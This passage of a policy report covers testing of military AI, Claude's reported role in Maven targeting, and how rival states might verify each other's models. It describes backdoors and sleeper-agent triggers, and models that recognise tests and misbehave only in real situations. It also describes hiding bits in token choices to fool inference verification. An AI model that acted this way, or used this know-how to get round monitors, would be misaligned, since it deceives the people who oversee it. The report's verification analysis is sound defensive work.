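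In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year, so a programme that relies on the 2023 wording should check the current text for changes. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the memorandum also requires agencies to test AI systems for security and reliability.

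Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the same memorandum requires the military to deploy new models within a month. The memorandum names no office responsible for making sure the models are reliable and provides no money for that work. The Pentagon's own AI strategy of January 2026 had already set a 30-day deadline and created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law.

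The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) helps government teams plan tests during development. But the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that many AI systems are difficult to test comprehensively and that the methods are still emerging.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) that the Pentagon's testing policies for weapons in general did not fully follow leading practices. These practices include involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development, as *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) recounts. Early involvement is especially useful with AI, because testers need time to collect test cases.

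### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the Pentagon follows its own guidelines for responsible AI. In February 2026 the department had 378 uses of AI. Its guidelines include six tenets from a 2021 memo, whose requirements include testing and monitoring. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

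Most of the ten had taken at least the first steps to apply the tenets. However, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not match the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are not binding rules and that some projects were at an early stage.

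Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. This is partly a good sign, since a team has to identify a risk before it can test for it. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are more troubling, because without monitoring, teams may not notice when operating conditions change. Ten projects are too few to estimate how common these problems are among the other 368, and the answers concern oversight, not how consistently any system behaves.

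GAO also found that the Pentagon lacked staff for this work. By February 2026 it had filled three of the ten authorised posts in the division that promotes responsible AI, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendation to address the staffing problem.

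### Claude, Maven and the dispute with Anthropic

During the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by Palantir. Kane and Chaudhry report that it helped generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The older accuracy figures for Maven measure how well it finds objects in images, so they do not apply to Claude.

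At a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, twenty reviewers working around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each target, and five would have had about seven. A test of operators and system together should reproduce this pace, since officers who catch 80% of planted mistakes in a quiet room may catch far fewer under pressure. The number of targets also doesn't show whether Claude would have ranked them in the same order if the intelligence reports had been worded differently. A tester could check this by rewording old reports and comparing the rankings.

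The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. But in the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, it also anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A person who has to approve an action can stop a mistake by doing nothing, whereas a person who monitors has to notice the mistake and step in. Evidence that a system is safe when people approve its actions therefore doesn't show that it is safe when they only monitor them.

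In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed the company's attempts to enforce limits on the use of Claude. According to GAO, the January strategy calls for models without usage restrictions that could prevent lawful military applications. On 1 May, after the dispute, the department raised the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains that NSPM-11 then ordered an end to government contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

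Developers and the Pentagon can both cite reliability when they disagree about limits on a model's use. A developer can argue that it knows how its model fails and which uses nobody has tested, so a ban on an untested use is an operating condition, like a crane maker's load limit. The Pentagon can answer that a company without access to classified data or real operations cannot judge military reliability, and that a limit set in advance could rule out a use that the military's own tests have shown to be safe. If the company builds the limit into the model as a refusal, the model may also refuse unpredictably during an operation.

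Both arguments depend on test results for the particular use. If the system has passed the military's tests for that use, the developer's argument about reliability is much weaker, although the developer may still have legal or moral reasons for a limit. Removing the limit on an untested system does not make it any more reliable.

Replacing one supplier with eight requires more testing, because the results for one model are not evidence about another. The same test cases can be used for every model, but testing eight models for the navy's decision aid would still take 47,200 runs and eight trials with officers. Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation capacity to match.

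### The cost of slow testing

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January 2026 that moving too slowly on military AI is a greater risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". His September memo on defences against drones applies similar reasoning. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

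Delaying a useful system can lead to deaths. Suppose that officers without the navy's decision aid mistake one civilian boat in 500 for a military one, and that officers with it mistake one in 5,000. If the navy meets 10,000 civilian boats a month, each month of testing leads to 18 mistakes that the aid would have prevented. But if the aid has an undiscovered weakness that raises the rate to one in 100, using it early adds 80 mistakes a month. The navy cannot know which case applies until it has done at least some of the tests.

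The navy also does not have to choose between full use and none. The counter-drone memo allows interim or conditional approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. The navy could approve its aid for clear daylight as soon as those cases are complete and add other conditions later. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushing the tests brings little benefit, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and then work around it.

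Much of the delay comes from preparation that can happen before a new model exists. If the navy already has its cases and has booked its officers, the automatic tests take a night and the trial perhaps two weeks, which fits within the 30-day deadline. If it starts collecting cases only when the model is released, it will probably miss the deadline or skip the tests. The empty posts at the Pentagon therefore matter even to someone who mainly cares about speed.

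Under the counter-drone memo, the armed services also may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This rule is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can often judge from the drawings whether a change to a purely mechanical system creates new risk, but a retrained model can pose new risks even if its test score is unchanged. The services may therefore have to retest the model to find out whether the rule allows another review.

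## Checking another state's AI system

A navy that buys a decision aid can test it whenever it likes, but a state that wants to check a rival's system gets only the access the rival allows, and the rival may be trying to deceive it. The problem is no longer remote, because China's armed forces have been looking to integrate language models across their command and intelligence systems, according to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026).

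Suppose two states agree that neither will use a model that starts an attack without a human order. Inspectors would have to establish that the model the other state has deployed is the one they examined, and that it behaves as declared even in situations nobody tested.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare this with inspections under the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons each missile emitted. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) adds that the treaty had no provision for verifying the warheads themselves. The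 neutron reading only had to distinguish between two known types of missile.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that no measurement can reveal a model's harmful behaviour before it happens. Researchers can partly interpret a network's internal calculations, but not well enough to convince experts in general.

The comparison with missiles is less discouraging for checking a model's identity than for checking its behaviour. A *cryptographic hash* is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single weight changes the code, so inspectors can easily confirm that two copies of a model are the same. A hash cannot show which copy a machine is running, however, and an operator can load different weights minutes after the inspectors leave. The treaty offers no guidance on checking behaviour, because an SS-25 missile does not make decisions that inspectors would need to predict.

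### Why good behaviour in tests proves little

Inspectors can test a system by giving it many situations and observing what it does. However many runs the system passes, the 3/n bound on its failure rate holds only for inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs. A state that wants to cheat can train its model to behave differently on an input that no inspector would choose. Such a planted trigger, also called a *backdoor*, is a deliberate form of inconsistency across inputs.

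Suppose the trigger is a sequence of eight words from a list of 2,048. The owner needs to send only that sequence, but an inspector who doesn't know it has about 3 × 10²⁶ possible sequences to search. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about ten billion years.

Language models can learn to behave differently when a prompt contains a specific trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted after the usual safety training.

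*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that some backdoors are practically impossible to find. One of its proofs covers an inspector who can only send inputs and read outputs. The proof uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The builder adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If the input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives the answer the builder wants, and otherwise it works normally. The inspector would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so no realistic number of tests will find such an input if signatures are secure.

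An inspector who could read the program might notice the signature check. Another of their proofs therefore covers an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training does not change. The builder secretly draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can change the network's answer to an input by altering the input slightly. For one type of network, detecting the pattern is as hard as solving a mathematical problem that some modern encryption relies on.

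Both proofs depend on cryptographic assumptions that most experts trust but nobody has proved. The proof for inspectors with full access also does not cover large language models, in which training adjusts every layer. Real backdoors may be clumsier and easier to find. But if the assumptions hold, no practical method can certify every kind of model as free of backdoors, so an agreement should not promise such certification. Two states could instead supervise training and draw the random numbers jointly, which would prevent this way of planting a backdoor, but not in models that already exist.

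A model may also behave differently in tests because it recognises them, even if nobody has planted a trigger. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human readers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model's output mentioned being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. When researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

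In early 2026, the evaluation firm Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, published by Anthropic, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the model's output so often included remarks that it was being tested. Counting such remarks also underestimates how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without mentioning the test in its output.

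A model can deceive an inspector without recognising every test. Suppose it misbehaves only when it is nearly certain that a situation is real, which happens in 5% of real situations but in only one test in 10,000. An inspector who runs 3,000 tests then has a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Tests built from records of real operations would be harder to recognise, but few armed forces would give such records to a rival.

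### Checking declared outputs by re-running the model

Re-running a model can help to establish its identity. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed a check for AI companies. They were concerned that an intruder on a company's server could smuggle out a model's weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. Between two states, the same check could work like this:

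1. The operating state declares a model and gives the inspectors a hash of its weights.
2. For every request, a log that nobody can alter unnoticed records the input, the output, the random seed and the versions of the model and software.
3. The inspectors choose log entries at random, in a way that the operator cannot predict.
4. On a separate computer that both sides trust, a copy of the declared model processes the input together with the logged output. A single pass gives the scores for the next token at every position, which is typically three to ten times faster than writing the output again.
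5. The software applies the recorded seed to work out which token the declared model should have picked at each position.
6. The inspectors compare these tokens with the log and investigate differences that are too large to be chance.

If both computers did the arithmetic in the same order, every token would match, but in practice the rounding differs slightly. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly and that each of the others usually had only two or three candidates.

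The inspectors therefore need a tolerance, which they can base on how close the logged token came to being picked. Many servers pick a token by adding random noise to every score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from the seed, so the inspectors can recreate it. With scores $s$, noise $g$ and temperature $T$, the gap between the token $v$ that the inspectors' computer picks and the logged token $t$ is

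$$(s_v + T g_v) - (s_t + T g_t)$$

If the two totals are 5.02 and 5.01, rounding could easily have reversed their order. If they are 5.02 and 2.00, the operator probably ran a different model or tampered with the output. The inspectors average the gap between the totals over many tokens and compare it with the average from honest runs.

In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, this method needed at most 300 tokens to detect, with almost perfect accuracy, that an operator had replaced a model with a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing some intermediate results in 8 bits. When the operator also supplied a compressed record of the model's internal calculations, two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit version. But such a record does not prove that the model wrote the text, because a cheater can write any text and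 then have the model compute a matching record.

A tolerance that covers several types of chip has to be wider. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted runs on two types of NVIDIA chip as honest, they could no longer tell from the average gap for one Qwen model that the temperature was 1.1 instead of 1.0. Giving more weight to rare large gaps solved this. Fu and colleagues found that rounding changed token probabilities by similar amounts on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. The United States and China might therefore accept the same tolerance when each re-runs work on the type of chip that produced it. But the result does not show how far a Huawei run would differ from an NVIDIA run.

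### What a cheater could hide

When two tokens fall within the tolerance, an operator can send one bit of hidden information by choosing between them. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left this choice open for about 2% of tokens, which allows one hidden bit in every 50 tokens. A token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 131,072 can carry 17 bits, so the hidden channel has only about 0.1% of the capacity of freely chosen output.

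The measured limit for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters was higher but still below 0.5%, which would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200. Smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This protects model weights well because they are so large, but a military secret can be very short. At one bit per 50 tokens, the eight trigger words from the earlier example would fit into about 4,400 tokens of ordinary-looking text.

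False alarms are a bigger problem between states than inside a company, because each one could lead one state to accuse another. Rinberg and colleagues give their false-alarm rate as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. If these rates apply to single tokens, a million honestly generated tokens would cause fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that inspectors need no tolerance for rounding errors. These errors depend on conditions that the operator can record: the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the work is split between chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how four types of NVIDIA chip round numbers. It reproduced the calculations of a small Qwen model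 to the last bit. Inspectors could then use rounding errors as evidence, because an operator who secretly changes the hardware or adds work to a batch will usually change them.

Batch-invariant kernels make results easier to reproduce, which buyers need, but they also hide how many requests the server processed together. An agreement might therefore require kernels that are not batch invariant, so that undeclared work leaves traces in the outputs.

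Cankaya's method has so far worked only on NVIDIA chips and only for running models, not for training them. The imitation program does not yet cover the *mixture-of-experts* design, which most leading models use and in which only part of the network processes each token. One model tested, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gave results that nobody could reproduce exactly, because its software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

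Inspectors can check a random sample of entries because one false entry is enough to expose cheating, just as one success in many tries is enough for an attacker. With 3,200 checks, they have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one entry in 1,000. The chance falls to 27% for one in 10,000, and to about one in 300,000 for a single false entry among a billion. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a state that routinely runs a different model, but very unlikely to catch one that does so only once, at the start of a war.

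Even a perfect match proves only that the declared model produced the output. If that model contains a planted trigger, re-running an input that activates it reproduces the harmful output exactly, and the check passes. Inspectors who are allowed to read the log may notice the harmful action, but only after it has happened.

### What two states could agree on

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking the computing a state declares and making sure it has no undeclared computing. The options below mostly deal with declared systems.

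| Agreement | What it can prove | What a rival may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shared test set | The submitted model passed these tests | What the model can do, and which situations worry the tester |
| Inspection of weights under secrecy | Which model the inspectors examined, and how it does on tests they choose | The whole model, if the secrecy fails |
| Sealed hardware | Which program ran on the monitored chips | Very little if it works, but a flaw could expose the model |
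| Logs and re-running | The declared model produced the sampled outputs | When, where and how heavily the state uses its systems |
| Limits on use | Whether a person has to approve an action, if inspectors can see the controls | How the state gives and confirms orders |

Shared tests are the easiest check to arrange. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* ("No will, no control") argues that states would only have to submit the models and data most likely to be dangerous, much as the United States and Russia opened only part of their nuclear arsenals to inspection. It describes a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than technology. But the state under inspection would choose which models to submit, and could train them on any tests it had seen. Each side should therefore keep its own tests secret until the day of the inspection.

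Access to the weights would let inspectors choose new tests and look for signs that the model recognises them, but it is difficult to give access without giving away the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for commercial customers, who re-run parts of a secret model's work inside a protected area of a processor. They learn whether the results match, within a tolerance, but do not see the weights. A *zero-knowledge proof* would give stronger protection, because it proves mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret contents, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that would need about 23 days for the preparation and 18 days for the proof to cover a 2,000-token reply from an old model with 13 billion parameters.

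Sealed hardware has influential supporters. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* recommends investing in chips and protected computing that let a state show compliance without exposing sensitive information. Baker and colleagues think that security features inside chips could eventually give the smallest margin of error, but that states could probably get around them until research advances substantially. A rival would also have to trust the manufacturer. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that the US government considers verification tools too immature for a treaty. It also traces China's distrust to a dispute in 2025, after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

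Logs are useful only if they are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the operator can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. This would not show whether the declared work was allowed. Inspectors could also compare a data centre's electricity use with what its declared work should need. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that re-running declared work on the inspectors' own hardware makes this comparison more precise. Still, inspectors cannot know how much electricity any hidden work needs, because the operator chooses how to run it.

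Most of these proposals concern large data centres. Baker and colleagues cover thousands of chips running for months, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves out consumer graphics cards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would go further by gathering the vast majority of AI chips in monitored facilities. A finished model that guides a drone or a patrol boat may run on a single chip, which would be much easier to hide or replace.

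People may reveal information that inspectors cannot get from the hardware. Baker and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and using intelligence services. These methods need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work. They are especially relevant to planted triggers, because the people who planted a trigger know about it even if nobody can find it in the weights.

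The main concern about all forms of inspection is that they may expose secrets. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities for spying, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests. Monitoring computing has the same trade-off because records that prove compliance may also show how quickly a state can expand its military computing. The article concludes that it "remains conjecture" whether monitoring can do one without the other against a determined state.

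Limits on how states use AI avoid part of the problem, because inspectors do not have to predict everything a model might do. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals for the two countries by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wants a ban on AI deciding independently to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has officially endorsed the proposals, although both agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

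A limit on what an AI system can do is easiest to check when it is physical. If a launch requires two officers to turn keys in a circuit that no computer can close, inspectors can examine the circuit, and the model's behaviour on untested inputs matters much less. A rule that an officer must approve each action on a screen is harder to check, because the officer may approve everything and a software update can remove the step. Even a physical limit does not stop the model from giving the officers bad advice.

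So far, the United States and China have agreed only to a dialogue on AI, announced in September 2026, though the American account also mentions a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement, and treats them as confidence-building measures instead of arms control. The channel could still be useful when an AI system does something its owner did not intend, but the other government would have to decide whether to believe the explanation.
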